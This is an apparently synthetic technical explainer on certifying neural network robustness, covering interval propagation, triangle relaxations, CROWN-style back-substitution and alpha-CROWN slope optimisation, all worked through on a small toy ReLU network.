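# Optimising linear relaxations to tighten certified lower bounds for neural networks

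## The problem: proving that no allowed perturbation changes the answer

Neural network verification aims to prove properties that hold for every input in a set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. The field's standard problem comes from image classifiers. A change to a picture that no person would notice can change a classifier's answer, and a certificate of robustness is a proof that, for one particular picture, no change up to a given size can do so. The fastest certification methods replace the network with a linear approximation that errs only on the pessimistic side, then find the worst case of that approximation. A network has infinitely many such approximations. All of them give valid bounds, but some bounds are much tighter than others, and the difference often determines whether the proof succeeds.

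### The margin and its minimum

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z (its pre-activation) through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Positive values go through unchanged and negative ones become zero. For a whole layer, with W for the weights, b for the constants and h for the values,

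z = W h_previous + b, and h = max(0, z).

The last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

A robustness claim needs a perturbation set, meaning the set of inputs that the guarantee must cover. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this set as a formal statement of what an adversary may do. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around a data point, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the data point's by at most ε, so the pixels of an image can change independently. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the straight-line distance from the data point, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. The two balls differ greatly in high dimensions. For an image of 784 pixels, the corners of the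 ℓ∞ ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 28ε from its centre. A certificate covers only its perturbation set, and neither ball matches what a person would count as the same picture. For example, shifting the whole image one pixel sideways can produce an input far outside both balls.

The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's score. If this margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set, the network never predicts that class. The network is robust at the data point exactly when this holds for every rival. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states the property this way, requiring the smallest margin over all allowed inputs and all rivals to exceed zero. With ten classes, there are nine minima to bound, one for each rival.

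Since subtraction is linear, the verifier can fold it into the network's last layer, which makes the margin the network's only output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that this also gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting, since the worst input for one score may not be the worst for the other.

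### A network small enough to solve by hand

Let the inputs x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1]. This square is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The first hidden layer has three neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + 1)

Three different outputs can sit on top of them, and each plays the part of a margin that someone wants to prove positive.

| Output | Formula | True minimum over the square |
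|---|---|---|
| Score A | y = h1 + h2 − 0.5·h3 + 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score B | 2.5 − h1 − h2 | 0.5 |
| Score C | ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(y) + 0.85 | 0.05 |

Score C has a second hidden layer, whose pre-activations are h1 + h2 and the y from Score A. All three minima are positive, so all three properties hold, and a good verifier should be able to prove them.

For Score A the minimum takes a few lines. On the square x1 + 1 is never negative, so h3 is simply x1 + 1, and

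y = h1 + h2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.3.

A ReLU's output is never below zero and never below its input. Summing these bounds over the two remaining neurons gives h1 + h2 ≥ 0 and h1 + h2 ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. When x1 ≤ 0, the first inequality gives y ≥ 0.3 − 0.5·x1 ≥ 0.3. When x1 ≥ 0, the second gives y ≥ 0.3 + 1.5·x1 ≥ 0.3. The score at (0, 0) is 0 + 0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the minimum is exactly 0.3.

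### Why large networks resist this treatment

We can also get the same answer mechanically. Neuron h1 switches on or off along one diagonal of the square and h2 along the other. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, and Score A is linear inside each one. A linear function on a triangle takes its minimum at a corner, so we only need to check five points: the centre, where the score is 0.3, the two left-hand corners of the square, where it is 0.8, and the two right-hand corners, where it is 1.8.

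Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that splitting each of a network's n ReLUs into its on and off cases can produce 2^n linear subproblems. The collision-avoidance networks they verified have 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10^90 subproblems. Their algorithm avoids most of the splits in practice, because many ReLUs do not matter for a given property. But they also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

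A reduction from the maximum-cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem in graph theory, shows why exact verification is hard. Give every node i of a graph an input x_i between 0 and 1, and give every edge between nodes i and j the two neurons ReLU(x_i − x_j) and ReLU(x_j − x_i), which add up to |x_i − x_j|. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) explains that the sum over all edges is convex in each input separately, so moving an input to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the larger sum never lowers it. The sum therefore reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1. Such a point divides the nodes into two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. Let the margin be K minus this sum. The margin is positive everywhere exactly when no division of the graph cuts K or more edges, and deciding whether that is true is the maximum-cut problem.

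The network in this reduction has one hidden layer and one output, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses a weighted version of the same construction to show that verification stays hard for any fixed input region with an interior, however simple its shape.

Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem tractable in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers how far an input can move before the answer changes, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified distance within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one for a network of n neurons. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks, but methods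 such as linear relaxation can still give good bounds on many of them.

Soltanalian shows that the hardness does not depend on weights that happen to line up. If NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, then no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every starting network, even after independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 is added to every weight and constant. The proof uses networks in which the gap between safe and unsafe cases grows in proportion to the network's size, fast enough that the accumulated noise almost never closes it. The result concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

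### Settling for a lower bound

A certified lower bound is a number that provably lies at or below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set. A positive bound proves robustness, so there is no need to compute the exact minimum. A method is sound if its bounds are always valid, however loose, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Exhaustively checking the pieces is both sound and complete. The faster methods are sound but incomplete.

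The cheapest of them is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer then maps them to

μ_new = W μ + b, and r_new = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it acts on the two ends of an interval directly. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

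In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The pre-activation x1 + x2 has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so its interval is [-2, 2]. The radius depends only on the absolute values of the weights, so x1 − x2 has the same interval. The pre-activation x1 + 1 has centre 1 and radius 1, so its interval is [0, 2]. These limits on the hidden pre-activations are called intermediate bounds and are written l and u.

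After the ReLUs, each of h1, h2 and h3 lies in [0, 2]. Score A then has centre 1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and radius 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so interval propagation places it between -0.2 and 4.8. The true minimum is 0.3. The bound of -0.2 is valid but too loose to prove that the answer stays the same. Score A could reach -0.2 only if h1 and h2 were both 0 while h3 was 2, which is impossible because h3 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1, where h1 + h2 = 2. Interval propagation includes this case because it does not account for the inputs that the three neurons share.

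A lower bound of -0.2 means that the rival's lead over the correct class never exceeds 0.2 anywhere in the square, but it doesn't determine the sign of the true minimum. A network with a harmful perturbation and a perfectly robust one can both have this bound, though for the robust one, a better method and more computation may produce a positive bound. Published results usually count such unresolved cases against the network. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, fell back on a relaxation if it timed out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Their reported error rates may therefore overstate the true ones.

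### Attacks bound the minimum from the other side

Evaluating the margin at any allowed input gives an upper bound on its minimum. An attack is a search for an input where this upper bound is low, ideally below zero. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues describe as repeated small steps that increase the classifier's loss. For a margin m the equivalent step is

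x ← Π( x − η · sign(∇m(x)) ),

where η is the step size and Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed input if the step has left the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π just clips each coordinate.

So the true minimum lies between the certificate and the attack:

certified lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ margin at the best input the attack found.

If the number on the left is positive, the network is robust. If the number on the right is negative, the network is not robust, and anyone can check the specific input that shows this. If the left is negative and the right is positive, robustness is undecided.

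An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so its failure only sometimes justifies the reading "probably robust". Score B shows one such reason. If PGD starts at (-0.5, 0), h1 and h2 are both off, the score is flat at 2.5, and the gradient is zero, so the search never moves. The same happens from anywhere in the left-hand triangle, which is a quarter of the square. Almost any other starting point leads to the true minimum of 0.5. Restarting from several random points fixes this toy case and is standard practice for the same reason.

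Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated, much worse inputs might exist. Gowal and colleagues show such an input near a picture of a handwritten eight. The picture kept its label through 200 PGD steps with ten restarts at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that the network labels a two. The clustering is therefore decent evidence about where gradient searches end up, but much weaker evidence about where the minimum is.

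Certificates can make the opposite error, since a loose one can fail on a robust model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. In 2019, Salman and colleagues compared bounds on the smallest harmful perturbation for a range of digit and photograph classifiers. The upper bound from PGD was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound. A weak attack or a loose certificate could have caused this gap.

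Current tools use both. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how one leading verifier usually proceeds. It runs PGD first, since a counterexample settles the question, and then computes a single sound bound. If that is inconclusive, it starts a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem into smaller cases. If time runs out, the tool reports an inconclusive result. A tighter bound at the second step avoids the slow search or shortens it.

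### The triangle relaxation

Tightening the bound starts with the question of which neurons cause the looseness. The intermediate bounds sort them:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | l | u | State over the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 + x2 | -2 | 2 | unstable |
| h2 | x1 − x2 | -2 | 2 | unstable |
| h3 | x1 + 1 | 0 | 2 | stable, always on |

A neuron with l ≥ 0 is on throughout the perturbation set, so the identity can replace its ReLU with no error. A neuron with u ≤ 0 is always off and outputs zero. A linear method has to approximate the ReLU only for unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, because their input range contains the kink.

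Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives up as little as possible. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, the equation h = ReLU(z) makes way for three linear inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The last bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three bounds enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. For h1, with l = -2 and u = 2, the upper line gives the bound h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1. When x1 + x2 = 0, the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle contains every value from 0 to 1.

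Replacing each unstable ReLU by its triangle turns the minimisation into a linear programme, which minimises a linear function of several variables subject to linear inequalities. (This assumes that the perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 ball adds a curved constraint, though the problem stays convex.) Linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time. The result is sound because every real run of the network satisfies all the inequalities. The programme therefore minimises over a set that includes all real runs, so its optimum, the LP bound, is at most the true minimum.

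How much lower the bound is depends heavily on l and u. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the linear bounds and the ReLU. For the triangle this area is −l·u/2, which is 2 for h1. Halving both l and u would cut it to a quarter. In a deep network, looseness in one layer's intermediate bounds also loosens the bounds of later layers. Interval propagation computes these bounds with very little work. Ehlers tightens them by solving two linear programmes per neuron, one for the smallest value it can take and one for the largest, then repeats the process with the narrower triangles. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may have millions of neurons, and so millions of these subproblems.

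The triangle is the smallest convex region for a single ReLU, but the triangles for several ReLUs together still allow combinations of values that no input produces. For example, at x1 = x2 = 0 they allow h1 = h2 = 1, although both neurons are off.

Computation is the more immediate obstacle. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes linear-programming solvers as computationally demanding on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. It reports that methods that propagate linear bounds through the layers are up to a few orders of magnitude faster. These methods keep the upper line of the triangle but use only one line below the ReLU, h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

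## Writing a family of valid linear lower bounds

Once each unstable ReLU has one line below it and one above it, a verifier can bound the margin by back-substitution, without a linear-programming solver. It substitutes the lines into the formula for the margin, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a general form of this procedure called CROWN, which produces a valid bound for every choice of the slopes α.

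### From the output back to the input

Suppose the verifier already has intermediate bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. It starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer plus a constant. Take one neuron in that layer, with pre-activation z and value h = ReLU(z), and let c be its coefficient in the sum. The verifier needs a linear expression in z that never exceeds c·h:

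| Neuron | Replacement for c·h |
|---|---|
| always on (l ≥ 0) | c·z |
| always off (u ≤ 0) | 0 |
| unstable, c ≥ 0 | c·αz |
| unstable, c < 0 | c·u(z − l)/(u − l) |

The sign of a neuron's coefficient matters because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. When the coefficient is negative, a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on the neuron, which the triangle's upper line, or chord, provides.

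The expression is now linear in the pre-activations of the layer. The verifier inserts z = W h_previous + b for each of them, multiplies out, and adds up the coefficients that land on each neuron of the layer before. This part is exact. The new expression has the same form as the old one, one layer closer to the input, and the verifier repeats both steps until it reaches the input itself. The result is a vector a and a constant k with

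margin(x) ≥ a·x + k for every x in the perturbation set.

Li and colleagues compare propagating these linear bounds to backpropagating gradients. Both go through the network from output to input and take a similar amount of computation.

In Score A the starting expression is h1 + h2 − 0.5·h3 + 0.8. Neuron h3 is always on, so x1 + 1 replaces it exactly, even though its coefficient is negative. Neurons h1 and h2 are unstable and have coefficient 1, so their lower lines α1(x1 + x2) and α2(x1 − x2) replace them. Collecting terms gives

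y ≥ (α1 + α2 − 0.5)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.3.

### Minimising over the ball

A linear function on a norm ball has a minimum in closed form. Write x = x0 + δ, where x0 is the data point and the ℓp norm of δ is at most ε. Hölder's inequality says that a·δ is never below −‖a‖_q ‖δ‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so

minimum of a·x + k = a·x0 + k − ε‖a‖_q.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖_p. For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The formula gives the exact minimum of the linear function because some allowed δ attains it. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives the minimising δ as δ = −ε·sign(a) for the ℓ∞ ball and δ = −ε·a/‖a‖_2 for the ℓ2 ball.

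For Score A the centre is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so the certified lower bound is

0.3 − |α1 + α2 − 0.5| − |α1 − α2|.

Zhu and colleagues also feed the minimising input to the real network. If the margin there equals the certified bound, the bound is exact. Otherwise, the difference indicates how loose the relaxation may be. They penalise this difference during training to make the networks easier to certify.

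The method takes little computation. Zhang and colleagues give its running time as O(m²n³) for a network of m layers with n neurons each. One factor of m comes from the intermediate bounds, because each hidden layer needs its own back-substitution. They bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

### A second hidden layer

Score C, which is ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(y) + 0.85, takes one more round. Interval propagation places h1 + h2 in [0, 4], so that neuron is always on. It places y in [-0.2, 4.8], so that neuron is unstable. The coefficient of ReLU(y) is −1, and the chord 0.96·(y + 0.2) therefore replaces it. Inserting the formula for y gives

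Score C ≥ 0.04·h1 + 0.04·h2 + 0.48·h3 − 0.11.

Neuron h1 affects the output along two paths, with coefficient 1 through h1 + h2 and coefficient −0.96 through y. These effects nearly cancel, as do those of h2. Finishing the substitution gives a lower bound of −0.11 − 0.08·max(α1, α2), which is best at α1 = α2 = 0, where it equals −0.11. This does not certify Score C, but it is much tighter than the −3.95 from interval propagation alone, which allows ReLU(h1 + h2) to be 0 while ReLU(y) is 4.8.

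The cancellation only happens if the verifier adds the two coefficients before it picks a line for h1. Picking a line for each path separately would still be valid, but the path with the positive coefficient would use the lower line and the other would use the chord. No choice of slopes would then give a bound above -1.55. In a plain layered network, the matrix multiplication does this addition. In a network with skip connections, where a layer's output also feeds a much later layer, the verifier has to track which coefficients are still to be added. Luna, a C++ tool that LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, keeps a count for every operation in the network and processes the operation only when all the later operations that use its output have contributed their coefficients.

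### Why every slope from 0 to 1 is valid

The proof for one neuron has two cases. If z ≥ 0, then αz ≤ z = ReLU(z), because α is at most 1. If z < 0, then αz ≤ 0 = ReLU(z), because α is at least 0. The bound would fail for positive z if α were above 1, and for negative z if α were negative.

Repeating this argument layer by layer proves the bound for the whole network. Replacing a ReLU never raises the expression, and passing through the weights leaves it unchanged. So the final linear function is at or below the margin at every allowed input, and its minimum is at or below the true minimum. The proof holds even if the chosen slopes give a loose bound. The slopes can differ from neuron to neuron, and the verifier can use a different set for each of the nine rival classes.

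Allowing lines that miss the origin would not improve the bound, because for any such line some member of the family αz is at least as high on the whole interval. Let sz + t be any line that stays below an unstable ReLU between l and u. The ReLU is zero at z = 0, so t ≤ 0. If s is between 0 and 1, the line sz is at least as high as sz + t everywhere. If s is above 1, the line z is at least as high between l and u, and if s is negative, the constant 0 is at least as high there.

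Above the ReLU, by contrast, the chord is the single best line, because any valid upper line must be at or above both (l, 0) and (u, u), and so at or above the chord everywhere in between. Zhang and colleagues also list steeper upper lines through (l, 0) as valid, but these are looser than the chord for every z above l. The parameter α appears only at unstable neurons with positive coefficients, because stable neurons need no approximation and unstable neurons with negative coefficients use the chord.

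In score B, 2.5 − h1 − h2, both unstable neurons have coefficient −1, so the chords 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 replace them. This gives the linear bound 0.5 − x1, whose minimum over the square is −0.5, while the score's true minimum is 0.5. The bound contains no α, so no choice of slopes can improve it.

For an upper bound on the output, the signs swap roles, and LeCates and Wu note that a lower line is then used wherever the accumulated coefficient is negative. Luna keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, since the best slope for one may be poor for the other. In a deep network, an early neuron's accumulated coefficient also depends on the slopes in later layers, so changing a later slope can flip the coefficient's sign and exchange the neuron's lower line for its chord. The bound does not jump at this exchange, because the coefficient is zero there.

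### Rules that fix the slopes in advance

The early methods computed α from l and u and never revised it.

Fast-Lin, the method of *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, α = u/(u − l). So does DeepZ, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues' *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Salman and colleagues point out that the two methods produce numerically identical bounds.

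With equal slopes, the lines enclose a parallelogram, and this slope minimises its area. For a slope s between 0 and 1, the lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line must pass through or above both (l, 0) and (u, u). The vertical gap between the lines is therefore at least −s·l and at least (1 − s)·u. The larger of these bounds is smallest when they are equal, which happens at s = u/(u − l). The parallelogram then has area −l·u, twice the area of the triangle.

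Equal slopes also save computation. A coefficient passing back through a ReLU is multiplied by the same slope whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so one chain of matrix products can serve the upper and lower bounds of every neuron in a layer. Zhu and colleagues attribute CROWN's extra computation to the loss of this property.

CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel, and its adaptive rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU itself. To the left of zero that area is α·l²/2, and to the right it is (1 − α)·u²/2. The total is

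u²/2 + α·(l² − u²)/2,

which is linear in α, so an endpoint always minimises it. The rule sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 when u < |l|. DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, uses the same area criterion, and Salman and colleagues report that it has the same precision as CROWN.

The adaptive rule certified larger perturbations than Fast-Lin on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest ε at which each method could certify an image, averaged over 100 test images. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the adaptive rule certified ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.00997 on average, against 0.00823 for Fast-Lin. Across two large networks and three norms, the gain was 19 to 26%, and the computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

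The simplest rule sets α = 0 at every unstable neuron. The lower line is then the constant 0, the same lower limit as in interval propagation, so the neuron's coefficient does not pass back to earlier layers. The line is exact when the neuron is off and has an error of up to u when it is on.

None of these rules depends on the output that the verifier is trying to bound. Salman and colleagues describe the choice of lines for each neuron as completely independent of the others. The rules measure the error of one neuron over its whole interval [l, u]. The certified bound depends on the combined errors of all neurons at the single input that minimises the final linear function, so a large error elsewhere in the interval does not loosen the bound.

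In the toy network, with the interval bounds used above, the best slopes are α1 = α2 = 0 for Score C and α1 = α2 = 0.25 for Score A. Both h1 and h2 have l = -2 and u = 2 in either case, so no rule that uses only l and u can be best for both scores.

### The four choices on Score A

Here l² and u² are both 4, so the area between the ReLU and its lower bound is 2 for every α. All slopes therefore tie under the adaptive rule's criterion, and its convention for ties sets both slopes to 1.

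| Slopes | α1 = α2 | Linear lower bound | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rule, tie set to 1 | 1 | 1.5·x1 + 0.3 | -1.2 |
| Equal slopes, u/(u − l) | 0.5 | 0.5·x1 + 0.3 | -0.2 |
| Zero slopes | 0 | −0.5·x1 + 0.3 | -0.2 |
| Slopes chosen for this score | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the last row certifies the score, and its bound equals the true minimum. The adaptive rule does worse than plain interval propagation, which gave -0.2, partly because of how the rule resolved the tie. If it had resolved the tie to 0, the bound would also have been -0.2, which still fails to certify the score. The table is consistent with the measurements on trained networks, because the adaptive rule can be better than equal slopes on average and still be a bad choice for a particular margin.

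With both slopes at 1, the linear bound falls towards the left edge of the square. At (-1, 0) both neurons output 0 and the real score is 0.8, but each lower line is at -1, so the bound is 2 too low. With both slopes at 0, the bound falls towards the right edge. At (1, 0) both neurons output 1 and the real score is 1.8, but both lower lines are at 0, so the bound is again 2 too low. Between these extremes, α1 + α2 = 0.5 cancels the −0.5·x1 that h3 contributes, and α1 = α2 cancels the x2 terms, so setting both slopes to 0.25 makes the linear bound constant over the square.

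The hand proof in the previous section used h1 + h2 ≥ 0 on the left half of the square and h1 + h2 ≥ 2·x1 on the right half. A slope of 0.25 gives a weighted average of these two inequalities, with weight 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, which holds on both halves.

The slopes do not have to be exactly right. For any two numbers s and t, |s| + |t| is the larger of |s + t| and |s − t|, so the bound for Score A equals

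0.3 − 2·max(|α1 − 0.25|, |α2 − 0.25|).

The lower bound is positive whenever both slopes are strictly between 0.1 and 0.4. That region covers 9% of the square of possible slopes, and none of the three fixed rules gives slopes inside it.

In a network of realistic size, we cannot get the best slopes directly from a formula like this. α-CROWN, the method of *Fast and Complete* (2020), searches for them by gradient ascent on the certified bound. The slopes can also be interpreted as multipliers in a dual problem, which determines how tight a bound such a search can reach.

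Fixed rules sometimes give exact bounds, which optimising the slopes cannot improve. Zhu and colleagues construct a small classifier with a V-shaped decision boundary for which Fast-Lin finds the true minimum margin at every data point on one side, even though some neurons are unstable.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Back-substitution needs only one valid line below and one valid line above each non-linear operation, so it also works for many operations other than ReLU. For smooth functions, the upper line often has a free parameter too.

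The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, convex for negative z and concave for positive z. Tanh has the same shape but ranges from -1 to 1. Where the function is convex, any tangent lies below it and the chord lies above it. The reverse holds where it is concave. CROWN uses these facts directly when l and u have the same sign. When the interval contains zero, its lower line is usually the tangent that passes through the right endpoint (u, σ(u)) and touches the curve at some negative z. Its upper line is usually the tangent that passes through the left endpoint (l, σ(l)) and touches the curve at some positive z. A binary search finds the points of contact. If no suitable point of contact lies inside the interval, CROWN uses the chord.

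A tangent through an endpoint is one of many valid lower lines, because the line can touch the curve anywhere between l and CROWN's point of contact. Moving the contact point changes the slope. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proposed choosing the bounding lines by optimisation, before α-CROWN did so for ReLU networks.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, use the slope itself as the parameter, which makes the sigmoid resemble the ReLU case. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Setting it equal to α and rearranging gives 2α(cosh z + 1) = 1, so a tangent of slope α touches the curve at

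z = ± arccosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The negative solution is on the convex side and gives a lower line, while the positive solution gives an upper line. Both lines have intercept σ(z) − αz. For α = 0.1, the contact points are about -2.06 and 2.06, the lower line is 0.1z + 0.319, and the upper line is 0.1z + 0.681.

The valid range of slopes for a sigmoid is narrower than for ReLU and depends on l and u. No tangent to the sigmoid is steeper than 1/4. On an interval that contains zero, the slope of the lower line can usually range from σ′(l), the slope of the tangent at the left end, to that of the tangent through the right endpoint. For example, the line 0.1z + 0.319 crosses the curve near z = 6.8, so it is valid only if u is no larger than that. Sometimes only one slope is useful on one side, and the chord is the best line there, but this cannot happen both above and below the curve unless l = u.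 Every sigmoid neuron with l < u therefore has at least one adjustable line, but adjusting it affects the bound only if the sign of the neuron's coefficient selects that line. Changing the slopes can change these signs, so the algorithm recomputes the signs at every step.

Chevalier and colleagues tested the method against α-CROWN on randomly generated four-layer networks. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, their bound was tighter in every trial, but by at most about 1%. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, the results ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter. Their method ran 8 to 360 times faster. They attribute the looser results to the intermediate bounds, which they computed by interval propagation alone. "Tightest" in their title refers to the relaxation of a single sigmoid with given l and u, so even the best tangent is loose when l and u are loose.

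### Sines and products

A sine can have several peaks and troughs in one interval. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) first check whether the chord, the line through the two endpoints, is a valid bound. If it is, they keep it fixed. Otherwise they use a tangent with an adjustable contact point. When the interval covers several cycles, the lower line can rest on the trough nearest either end. One parameter covers both options because the horizontal line at height -1 touches both troughs. As the parameter changes, the line starts tilted one way against the left trough, becomes horizontal, and then tilts the other way against the right trough. For GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they use the chord as the upper line and an adjustable tangent as the lower one when the interval contains zero.

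Products of two variables occur in the attention layers of transformers and in many formulas from control engineering. Let v range over [l_v, u_v] and w over [l_w, u_w]. Both v − l_v and w − l_w are non-negative, so their product is too, and multiplying it out gives a plane below vw. The other three combinations of endpoints work the same way. These four inequalities form the McCormick envelope:

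- vw ≥ l_w·v + l_v·w − l_v·l_w
- vw ≥ u_w·v + u_v·w − u_v·u_w
- vw ≤ l_w·v + u_v·w − u_v·l_w
- vw ≤ u_w·v + l_v·w − l_v·u_w

Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and the same holds for the upper planes. Shi and colleagues introduce one weight between 0 and 1 for each pair, so the bound on a product is adjustable whatever the sign of its coefficient. Earlier work chose the planes to minimise the volume between the upper and lower bounds. Shi and colleagues point out that this choice is optimal for the single multiplication but not necessarily for the network's final bound.

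The choice of weight can greatly affect the bound. For example, let v and w both range over [-1, 1], and suppose the output is vw + v + w. This equals (1 + v)(1 + w) − 1, so its true minimum is -1. The two lower planes for vw are −v − w − 1 and v + w − 1. The volume between the plane and the surface is the same for both, and for every weighted average of them. Replacing vw with the first plane gives the constant -1, which is exact, while replacing it with the second gives 2v + 2w − 1, whose minimum is -5.

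## Choosing the slopes by gradient ascent

α-CROWN treats the certified bound as a function of the slopes and searches for its highest value. Write L(x, α) for the linear function that back-substitution produces with slopes α. For fixed slopes, the certified lower bound is the minimum of L over the perturbation set C. The best bound in the family is therefore

maximum over α in [0, 1]^N of ( minimum over x in C of L(x, α) ),

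where N is the number of unstable neurons. The minimum over x is there because the guarantee must cover the worst input. The maximum over α is there because every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can keep the highest.

LeCates and Wu write the objective this way. The lower-bound formula in *Fast and Complete*, which introduced the method, has a minimum in both places. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes tightening the bound. Taken literally, the formula would give the worst slopes in the family, and for Score A it would return -1.2 instead of 0.3.

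The dual norm gives the inner minimum g(α) in closed form, so only the search over α remains. The value g(α) is the certified bound for slopes α. α-CROWN made the search fast enough to run thousands of times inside a larger verifier.

### The procedure

1. Compute l and u for every hidden neuron, and find the unstable ones.
2. Set each slope by a fixed rule, usually CROWN's adaptive rule.
3. Run back-substitution with the current slopes and evaluate g(α).
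4. If g(α) is the highest value so far, store it together with its slopes. If it is positive, stop, because the property is proved.
5. Differentiate g with respect to every slope.
6. Take a step uphill and clip the result: α ← clip(α + η∇g(α), 0, 1), where η is the step size.
7. Return to step 3 until the budget of iterations runs out, then report the stored value.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe much the same loop for a network that rebuilds images from noisy radio signals. They note that DeepPoly is the special case with zero iterations. Their network uses the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number a instead of by zero. For a ≤ 1, the valid lower slopes therefore run from a to 1, and the slopes are clipped to that range.

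Step 5 needs no special code because back-substitution consists of matrix products, multiplications by slopes, and choices that depend on signs. The software used to train neural networks can differentiate all of these automatically.

The derivative also has a simple meaning. Let x* be the input that minimises L for the current slopes. For an unstable neuron j with a positive coefficient c_j,

∂g/∂α_j = c_j · z_j,

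where z_j is the neuron's pre-activation at x*, computed with the chosen lines in place of any earlier ReLUs. So the slope rises if the neuron is on at the worst input, and falls if it is off. Unlike the fixed rules, the gradient depends on the one input that determines the bound. A neuron with a negative coefficient uses its chord, so its derivative is zero.

### Score A from the adaptive rule's slopes

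The adaptive rule starts Score A at α1 = α2 = 1, where the linear bound is 1.5·x1 + 0.3. The coefficient of x2 is zero, so every point on the left edge of the square minimises the bound. Automatic differentiation normally takes the derivative of |t| at t = 0 to be 0, which here amounts to choosing the point (-1, 0). Both pre-activations are -1 there and both coefficients are 1, so the gradient is (-1, -1). The two slopes stay equal from then on.

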